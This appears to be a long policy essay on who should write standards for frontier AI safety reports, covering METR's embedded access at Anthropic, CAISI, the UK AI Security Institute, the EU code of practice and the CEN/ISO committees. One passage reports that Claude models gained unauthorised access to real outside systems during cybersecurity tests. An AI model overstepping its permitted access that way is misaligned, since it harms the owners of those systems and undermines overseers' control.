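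Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls within one of its categories. It compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while METR stays only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

The study of research speed, published in November, illustrates what outsiders can learn from close access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

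The main statistical estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Publishing all of these results lets readers see how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices, which they couldn't see from a single interval. A standard setter could require developers to do the same.

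Readers could see much less of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk than METR could. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate worry, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers mostly have to trust METR, because they cannot check its conclusions against the redacted evidence.

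With the same access, METR also questioned one of Anthropic's judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders who can see the private evidence may therefore disagree with a developer about what its own policy requires. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

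Redaction would cause a problem for a standard setter that recruited embedded evaluators. Suppose a drafter learned while working inside a developer that a common test misses an important ability, and therefore wants to require a longer test. During the consultation, a company objects that the longer test is wasteful. The drafter may know why the company is wrong but not be allowed to say so. The board would then have to drop the clause, defend it without using what the drafter knows, or ask the public to take it on trust. The last option would make people rely on opaque judgement, and Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop that way.

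Giving outsiders access can be useful even before they analyse anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed some. The company came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This didn't require rare expertise from METR's staff, since Anthropic found the gap while preparing what it had agreed to share.

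Sharing secrets with outsiders also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near misses and has since spent more on security. A standards board that held confidential details from every developer would be a more attractive target. It could reduce the risk by having its staff read the most sensitive material at the developers' offices and keep only what they need for the rule.

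Neither company's arrangement lets outsiders rule out deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest. The next level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word, which is roughly what embedded access offers. At the top two levels, auditors would increasingly check for themselves what they take on trust at lower levels, but Brundage and colleagues consider these levels not yet feasible.

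### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

A board full of former developer staff would resemble an FASB made up mostly of former preparers, which none of the accounting studies covered.

Accounting also has a licensed profession. An accountant who moves from EY to the FASB has passed the same exam as accountants at every other firm, and can lose the licence for misconduct regardless of employer. AI evaluators have no equivalent. A developer's evaluation team may be excellent, but its members learned much of the job from each other, and outsiders cannot easily tell sound practice from local custom. Licensing could eventually help with this, but someone would first have to decide what the exam should cover.

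Evaluators outside the labs often have to set new criteria for each client. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she helps clients define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". By contrast, a financial auditor who disagrees with a client can point to a rule that neither of them wrote.

Universities are also a source of independent experts, but less so for AI than for accounting. Accounting professors teach the standards, study their effects and sometimes join the board that sets them, as Catherine Shakespeare was due to do in 2026. They can read the same published accounts as everyone else. Computer science departments teach machine learning and measurement well, but a professor cannot study a developer's largest training run from the outside. An AI standards board could recruit academics for their statistical judgement and then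 give them access, though they would need time to learn what to look for.

Frontier AI also has fewer possible employers than accounting. Thousands of companies prepare accounts, so a former FASB member who has annoyed one of them can work for another, or for an investor who liked the stricter rule. METR lists five developers with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A drafter whose rule made reports more expensive for all five would have few other frontier developers to work for. This makes the "rent seeking" account of the revolving door more plausible in AI than it was for the SEC's lawyers.

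Knowledge of frontier AI also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of auditing. A PCAOB chair can spend five years out of accounting practice, becoming more independent, and still be competent, because the basic methods of an audit change slowly. Someone who left a frontier developer five years before the end of 2026 would have left before ChatGPT was released. That person might be a fine chair but could not say from experience how long a test of a current AI agent should run. People who leave AI developers may lose their competence before they become independent, unless they keep working with recent models somewhere else.

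Shares are the easiest tie to measure. If a drafter still holds $3 million of shares in a former employer, a rule on internal models that reduced the company's value by 0.5% would cost the drafter $15,000. That may not change anyone's vote, but a rule that delayed a major launch could cost many times as much. A strict rule might also raise the value of the shares if smaller rivals could not afford to comply, so a shareholder's support for strict rules does not prove independence.

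Most FASB standards affect thousands of companies, while a standard for frontier safety reports would apply to only a few. If a drafter held shares in one developer, nearly every vote would affect that company's costs. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. That restriction is too narrow for a standard setter, because shares in any developer could create a conflict of interest.

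Selling the shares solves most of this, if the person can sell. Holders of shares in a listed company can usually sell quickly, although people who recently left the company may face trading restrictions. Shares in an unlisted company may have no buyer until the company arranges a sale. Many index funds hold shares in Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, so a ban on indirect holdings would exclude many ordinary savers to prevent a very small conflict.

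## Government bodies as the standard setter

Government is an obvious place to look for evaluators who hold no shares in a developer, because US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own investments. But a public employer brings its own pressures, so a government body should be judged on more than its conflict-of-interest rules. The most important questions are who works there and where they came from, what the body can pay, which models it can access, whether it may publish, and who can remove its leaders.

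| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | Small technical staff, few from developers at the top | Senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Officials, helped by outside academics and contractors |
| **Money** | $10 million to $15 million a year | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
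| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power since August 2026 |
| **Publication** | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues, partly in developers' own reports | Developers' full reports stay confidential |
| **Control of leaders** | Commerce Department and White House | Ministers | European Commission |

### NIST and its AI center

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's measurement agency. It has long worked with companies on technical standards, and it drafts material for international committees. Its AI testing office opened in November 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.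 Nearly everything described below happened while it was called CAISI.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million appropriation. According to Transformer, the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

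Pay is a separate problem that a bigger budget would not fix, because most federal salaries are capped. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the cap, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. Some also hold shares in private companies, which makes them harder for the government to employ. Federal jobs have also looked insecure. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and described the AI institute as effectively finished. The institute survived, but people choosing between a federal job and one at a developer would have noticed the threat.

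To get around the cap, the Federation proposes a research center that an outside organization would run for the government under more flexible hiring rules, as Caltech does with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A small center for AI would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent centers have taken about 18 months to set up. The idea is sensible, but the government would still need its own experts. A department that sponsors such a center must show that it can evaluate the center's work, and the Federation wants CAISI to provide the oversight. If CAISI's own staff were too few or too junior, they would defer to the contractor.

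CAISI has access to unreleased models because developers allow it. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with its predecessor in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, and Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up a broader voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government a model up to 30 days before wider release. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought the order was handing CAISI's work to a new group, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

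The same report said that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented the order, though it could keep testing and sharing results inside the government. A letter of 26 June from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, and noted that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing.

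There is a reasonable case for withholding test results that would help an attacker. Halting all public assessments is much harder to reconcile with setting standards. The FASB publishes drafts and explains its reasons, so critics can respond to them. A CAISI drafter, like a former embedded evaluator, might be unable to disclose the evidence behind a clause, but in the drafter's case the government would be the one keeping it secret.

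### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic, so he had recent frontier experience, which is scarce outside the developers. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days after he took charge.

Accounts differ on why the administration dropped Burns. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the Commerce Department's account, which is that it decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the paperwork to join. Anthropic was openly fighting with the administration at the time. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pentagon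 head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk.

People worried about expertise capture could have objected to Burns too, because he came straight from Anthropic, whose models he would be testing. They might have wanted him to sell any shares, stay out of matters involving Anthropic for a time, or wait before starting. Those remedies would apply equally to someone from Google, but the reported objection was to Anthropic in particular. Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI, kept his post at CAISI. He had left OpenAI five years earlier, which is a real difference from Burns, but Anthropic was also in a fight with the Pentagon and OpenAI was not.

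The replacement, Chris Fall, had worked at the research non-profit MITRE, the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research, so CAISI moved further from the developers. It also became more exposed to politics, because any future director would know that the White House could end the job within a week. Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, NIST's director and a former engineering dean, would become CAISI's acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

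Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had by then been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

If the critics are right, a body with no former lab staff could still give developers what they want. The industry would influence it through the president's advisers, which is closer to Stigler's account of capture than to expertise capture. Something like this may have happened when the government restricted access to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI appears to have tested at least one of them days before, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president,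 in which the tests had little influence.

One removal can't show how common this is, but it should worry anyone who wants to ban developers' former employees from a standard setter. Whoever controls appointments could use the ban as a respectable pretext for removing a director they disliked. The ban would also shrink the list of possible successors, and some of those left might owe their position mainly to political favor.

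### Paul Christiano's two positions

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor (U.S. Commerce Department, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI in a different role, though accounts of the details differ. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined the boards of both the company and its non-profit parent, and refers to his government work in the past tense. Financial News (2026) also treats him as a former official. The non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is the more direct source. It announced that he has joined its board and its safety and security committee, and that he is a non-voting observer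 on the company's board. It also said that he is a senior technical adviser at CAISI and will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

The recusal has to be that broad because the Foundation controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, and a harsh finding about a rival's model could help OpenAI. But the government now employs one of the people best qualified to judge a frontier evaluation, and he is not allowed to work on one. This is an example of premise 4 of the staffing argument, since the rule that deals with the conflict of interest also removes the expertise.

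Recusal would be even more awkward at a standard setter, where nearly every rule would affect OpenAI, so a drafter in Christiano's position would have little left to do.

Financial News reports suspicions that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. Christiano's appointment could just as well make OpenAI more careful, since his committee oversees safety across the company. Either way, OpenAI gains someone who knows how the government tests models. The Foundation lists that experience among his qualifications, much as an audit firm might when it hires from the PCAOB.

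### Bills to enlarge or move CAISI

No law requires CAISI to exist, and several bills would change that.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the center into law, has advanced furthest. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 18 June, and the House Science Committee sent it to the full House a week later by 29 votes to none. Roll Call (2026) reported that the committee put off any changes to the funding level, although its chairman, Brian Babin, said the money should perhaps exceed even the increases members had proposed. House rules held the bill to $20 million.

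The Great American AI Act is more ambitious. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reports. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks, and have CAISI license the outside auditors who check compliance. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a third proposal, from six House members in July, that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors to check the security of the most powerful models.

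| Proposal | Effect on CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Legal footing, $20 million, a study of moving it out of NIST | Approved in committee on 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, a move out of NIST but not out of Commerce, power to license auditors | Discussion draft from June 2026, which its sponsors have tried to pass in pieces |
| House bill on independent security audits | None stated; accreditation would fall to its parent department | Proposed in July 2026 |

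Anything that has not become law by early January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

The Great American AI Act comes closest to making CAISI a standard setter. Auditors can't check a risk report without knowing what it should contain, so the office that licensed them would probably have to specify that. But CAISI's own guidance would remain voluntary. The draft would also override some state laws for three years, which is a large part of why Transformer thought it had almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

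Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence. An administration could then no longer simply abolish the office, but the director would be less protected. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that under the Great American AI Act the Commerce secretary would appoint the director. A future director would be as easy to remove as Burns was unless the law also set a fixed term, as FASB members have, or limited the grounds for dismissal.

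Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety, while the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and long experience of national security work. A move might improve CAISI's access and computing power, but its director would still work for a cabinet secretary.

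OpenAI has also asked Congress for a stronger CAISI. Under its June plan, CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release, using methods developed with the companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, accepts that the government now lacks the necessary access, methods and talent, but points out that it could acquire them and evaluate models on its own. Developing the methods jointly is a choice made for speed. Expertise capture can happen this way even if nobody moves between the companies and CAISI, because, as Khan warns, a body that keeps updating its standards is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it".

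The strictness of the rule would also depend on CAISI's staffing. Under the plan, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. A developer would then have little reason to object to a demanding test if CAISI had too few staff to finish it in time.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has done best at hiring people with frontier experience, and many of its senior staff learned the work at AI developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and before that worked at OpenAI. In 2025 the government appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency.

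The institute has managed this on civil service pay. Job adverts have offered technical staff up to about £145,000, far less than a senior researcher earns at a developer. The institute's size and reputation probably help it recruit, since people who want to test frontier models in the public interest can join a large team already doing it. CAISI's skilled staff have fewer colleagues and, since June, can't publish their results.

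According to Transformer, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. This is good evidence that the institute's testers can find important problems, but weaker evidence of how they compare with CAISI's. Developers choose what goes into a system card, and CAISI may have found problems that it reported only inside the government.

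Like CAISI, the AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill, since it has no regulatory powers and developers give it access voluntarily. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote in its first years, describes third-party evaluators as often having legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest, and also as constructive partners to developers. Both descriptions can be true, but an evaluator that needs developers to grant it access again has a reason to be tactful.

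The same account complicates the idea that a government tester will have different habits from a developer's. It sets out three levels of testing:

- automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks from start to finish
- standard tests with some manual elicitation, which take one to two weeks
- intensive tests with full teams of experts, which can take several weeks and follow only if earlier results cause concern

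The government tester in the earlier invented example was used to six weeks, but two weeks was standard at the real institute. Its testers worked to developers' launch dates and said that running rigorous tests on tight timelines was a key challenge. A drafter can evidently come to accept the industry's schedule as normal without ever being paid by the industry.

They admitted, however, that they did not know whether a quick test might miss an ability that a longer one would reveal, and that they had a long way to go before they could claim to draw out the most that a motivated attacker could get from a model. A drafter who had thought about those problems would be less likely to write a rule that treats two weeks as enough for testing.

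The institute's staff had also noticed that elicitation can inflate a model's score if evaluators improve the model's instructions on the same tasks they later use to score it. The institute therefore kept the two sets of tasks separate. A reporting standard could require every developer to do the same and to say so in its report. Drafters would need some experience to think of this requirement, even though it would take only one sentence to write.

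The institute judged that the science was not yet mature enough for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. A reporting standard that only required developers to disclose their testing effort would be much less demanding, and the institute probably knows enough to draft one now.

The UK institute has been more independent of politics than CAISI, but more through luck than through better protection. Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer counts the institute's close links to government among its strengths. Those links help while ministers want its advice, but no statute would prevent a less friendly government from replacing its leaders or cutting its budget.

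### The EU code of practice and the people who wrote it

The European Union has the nearest existing case of outsiders writing a standard for frontier safety reports. In 2024 and 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organized the drafting of a code of practice and had independent chairs and vice-chairs write it. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the office a model report that describes the model, documents its evaluations and safeguards, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The public gets at most a summary of this report.

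The AI Office invited applications and chose the chairs for their expertise and their independence from developers. It also tried to balance gender and geography. Matthias Samwald is a professor in Vienna, and Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal. Most of the others who worked on the safety chapter came from universities and policy institutes, and some had helped to build the UK institute. The selection addressed interests that might compromise a chair's impartiality but, as at the FASB, did not address the beliefs a person already held.

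Nearly a thousand participants could comment on the drafts. Developers could comment too, and they also had their own workshops with the chairs. This made sense because developers know best whether a requirement is practicable. But it gave them repeated chances to explain what was normal, and most of the people listening had not run a frontier evaluation themselves.

Companies could also refuse to sign the code. Meta did, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Even independent drafters who want signatures have to write something companies will accept. A binding standard would weaken that pressure, though companies could then lobby or go to court.

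It is hard to say how much the developers changed the text. The code calls for independent outside evaluators but lets a developer go without them in certain cases, such as when it has looked for qualified ones and found none. Developers had an obvious interest in that exception, but a neutral drafter might also have included it because there are so few such evaluators. Much of the chapter's structure also follows safety policies that the large developers had already adopted, which could mean that the drafters borrowed good practice or took the industry's approach for granted.

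Even so, the result counts against the staffing argument. A group led by academics was not ignorant, and it was stricter than the legislatures of California and New York, at least on elicitation. But the chairs finished their work in July 2025, so someone else has to keep deciding what counts as state of the art.

That task now falls mainly to the AI Office. Its legal powers give it an advantage over CAISI and the UK institute, but recruiting may be harder. Commission jobs generally require EU citizenship, which excludes many of the people who have tested frontier models.

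The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the office to a systemic risk. Members must be independent of AI providers and publish their declarations of interest. The panel can bring in researchers who would never become Commission officials, but it advises and does not draft, and the Commission chooses its members.

An American standard setter could copy some of this work. Khan suggests that Congress start from the disclosure requirements in the EU code and California's law, because it could set up transparency rules faster than any other part of a federal scheme. The existing texts use different definitions and thresholds, so combining them would take substantial drafting. Khan also wants developers to file an unredacted report with a regulator, and somebody to rule on disputed redactions. That person would need to know which omissions could change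 a reader's view of the risk, which they couldn't learn from a copied text.

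## International standards committees as the standard setter

The EU code covers general-purpose models. For AI used in hiring, policing and other areas the AI Act calls high-risk, the European Commission has asked private standards committees to supply the technical detail. These committees already have procedures, members in dozens of countries and a role in EU law, so a government that wanted a standard for frontier safety reports could ask one of them to write it. The drafters would keep their ordinary jobs, some of them at companies the standard governs.

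### How the committees work

The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, belongs to two worldwide federations of national standards bodies. According to ISO, it was created in 2017, and the American member, ANSI, runs its secretariat. It had published 45 documents by 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Its European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to CEN and CENELEC, which set it up in June 2021. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries.

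Neither committee employs its drafters. A company joins a national body, pays a fee and asks for a seat on the "mirror committee" that decides the country's position. The national body also nominates experts to the working groups, which write the standards. Experts typically have to find their own funding, so in most cases an employer pays for their time and travel. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies.

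Working groups decide by consensus, which ISO defines as no important interest keeping up its opposition, even if not everyone agrees. Countries vote later. At ISO each country has one vote, and a draft passes if two thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 36 countries vote, ten can block the draft by voting against it.

Newcomers can take part in standards committees. James Davenport, an academic who leads JTC 21's group on data and bias, asked for more input in his slides and told readers to seek nomination or send him papers. In the outline of a draft standard, the entry for measures of bias reads "help welcomed" (Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). An evaluator with a few free weeks could have had a real effect on that text.

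### One standard from request to publication

EN 18286 sets out how a company that provides high-risk AI should organise its quality management, meaning its procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and incident reporting. It is the first standard JTC 21 has completed for the AI Act.

| Date | Step | How a drafter's employer could shape it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards | Little, once the request is fixed |
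| 2023–2024 | JTC 21 argues over using an existing international standard | Promote a text its own staff edited |
| Until October 2025 | A working group writes the draft | Offer its internal policy as a starting point and send several experts |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | Comment through several national bodies |
| 11 June 2026 | Approval vote closes | Persuade mirror committees and lead delegations |
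| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | None |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard takes legal effect | Little, since Commission officials review the text |

The later dates come from CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The whole process took 41 months, only a little longer than the roughly three years an ISO standard usually takes.

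Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in *Bias baked in* (2025) that the argument over the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, took more than a year. One expert who sat on both the international committee, SC 42, and the European one, JTC 21, told the group that American technology companies had pushed hard for Europe to adopt 42001. The Microsoft employee who had edited 42001 at SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for the European text.

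The push failed. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that 42001 did not fully match the Act (Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). The main difficulty was that "risk" in 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the first meaning could weigh harm to the public against its own profit. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what it could and wrote the rest from scratch.

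Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standard setting for years, described a subtler kind of influence to the Observatory. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the frame. The company may sincerely think its policy is good practice. For a standard on frontier safety reports, the companies with such policies would be the developers.

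### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies described as members. It found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
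|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the members listed. The Observatory admits that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim of membership, but it sees no reason to think that some kinds of members report their membership more than others. That seems too optimistic, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise membership than a civil servant does. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share from corporations and consultancies could be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the missing 57 were.

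The European Commission accepted in that reply that industry supplied most participants. But a year later it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that only members can open.

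Membership may have changed between the two findings, or they could describe the same people. If the Observatory's 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the non-industry share of its sample would have been 62%. So how much of the committee counts as industry depends largely on who pays the consultants, and they do not have to declare their clients publicly. Deloitte and EY each had several people on the committee. Apart from any client's wishes, both firms could expect to sell advice on whatever standard came out.

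Among the largest technology companies, the Observatory counted four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had a single representative. The Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The list was self-reported and compiled around the end of 2024, so this doesn't prove that the two companies stayed away, and no newer public count settles the question. But if the list is roughly right, JTC 21 had many members whose employers had a stake in the standards and few who had tested a frontier model. The committee could therefore favor industry and still lack the expertise to decide how long a test should run.

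National committees look similar. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. The British committee had 89 members, with over half from industry, including Google and Meta, and two from civil society. But attendance matters more than membership. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the standards.

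### Company engineers and the public interest

Historians of standard setting have judged company engineers fairly favourably. According to the Observatory's summary, Yates and Murphy's *Engineering Rules* credits them with technically sound standards that markets would have produced much later and governments were rarely willing to set. Büthe and Mattli give more weight to the firms that employed the engineers.

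Commercial stakes seem to change how committees behave. In a 2012 study of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, the economist Timothy Simcoe linked a slowdown in its work between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial. Engineers who only wanted a working protocol would have had less to disagree about, but conflict between firms can also protect the public.

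All of this research concerns standards that let products work together, where a bad choice hurts the companies too. Safety reports are different because the developers could all be content with a weak rule.

The expert who sat on both committees told the Observatory that nobody at SC 42 had challenged the definition of "risk" until JTC 21 looked at it with a law in mind. JTC 21 had more varied members than SC 42, where convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. So two committees with overlapping expertise reached different views of the same text, and the one with more outsiders was stricter, which is roughly the comparison needed to show expertise capture.

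This comparison falls short of proof, because only JTC 21 had to satisfy a statute, and that may explain the whole difference between it and SC 42. The drafters also took the definition of risk from ISO's general template for management standards, which already defined it in terms of an organisation's objectives, so AI companies didn't devise it. The drafters seem to have followed a professional habit that suited their employers and that they had no reason to question.

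The same expert described a more deliberate kind of influence. Lobbying at SC 42 often left its standards as recommendations, the expert said, because "requirements cost industry a lot of money". If this single anonymous account is right, the drafters knew what a stricter rule would look like and avoided it because of their employers' interests.

### What the committees have written, and what is missing

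The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union body, lists eleven AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC. The subjects include terminology, data quality, unwanted bias and environmental sustainability. A standard setter for frontier safety reports could reuse some of their definitions.

EN 18286 is more useful. The October 2025 draft has clauses on testing, documentation, changes to a system and the reporting of serious incidents. A developer that followed them would have a clear record of who ran which evaluation and when. But a well-documented two-week test could still be too short, because the standard governs how a company organises testing without setting how thorough it must be. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the Observatory that standards tend to concentrate on process,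 which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

None of these documents specifies how much elicitation is enough, whether to cover internal models, or how to state uncertainty. The Commission did not ask JTC 21 to address these questions, because its request covers only high-risk systems.

The Commission's quality criteria would also complicate a request on frontier models. When the Commission reviews a standard, it checks that tests are reproducible, that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and that requirements apply to the product and not to the company's competence or resources. A rule to continue elicitation until the score stops rising would be hard to reconcile with these criteria, because the result depends on the team's skill and budget. But EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources, so the criteria are evidently flexible.

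Work on the remaining high-risk standards continues. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) listed risk management, cybersecurity and logging among the areas the wider set of standards would cover. The EU amended the Act that month, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Researchers at Birmingham had already suggested that the Commission use the delay to write specifications itself, through a more open process (University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). The Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it did not plan to do this, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

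If a committee had begun three years of work on an elicitation standard when the Commission sent its request in May 2023, it would have started when models could barely act as agents and published after agents had begun to work on tasks lasting a day. A committee this slow could write a useful rule on disclosing elicitation effort, which would go out of date slowly, but not one setting a minimum level of effort.

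### Letting public staff write the first text

In March 2025, NIST began a pilot that addresses the empty page problem Shrishak describes. NIST staff collect comments and write a "zero draft", then give it to a standards committee, which revises and approves it in the usual way. The first topics included the documentation of models and datasets and the testing and evaluation of AI systems, both of which are close to what a frontier safety report contains.

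The arrangement changes who has to persuade the others. If a developer writes the first draft and uses the phrase "reasonable elicitation effort", a consumer group has to notice the weakness and win support for something stricter. If NIST writes the draft and requires disclosure of the computing budget, the developer has to argue in front of the other members for removing that requirement. Committee members with little time tend to leave a competent draft mostly alone.

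A zero draft from NIST offers modest protection. The committee can still rewrite all of it, NIST's staff learn much of what they know from the companies that comment, and the agency has the political and hiring problems described earlier. But a zero draft needs only a handful of capable public employees for some months, and they are far easier to find than a full-time board. Even an imperfect draft would give outsiders a public text to compare with the committee's final version.

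### Expertise on loan

Committee experts keep their jobs while they serve. FASB members have to leave their firms, but nobody on SC 42 or JTC 21 has to give up a salary, shares or a promotion. An expert's manager may read the draft and decide whether the expert goes to the next meeting. This tie to an employer is stronger than any in the research on former auditors, and those findings offer little reassurance about it.

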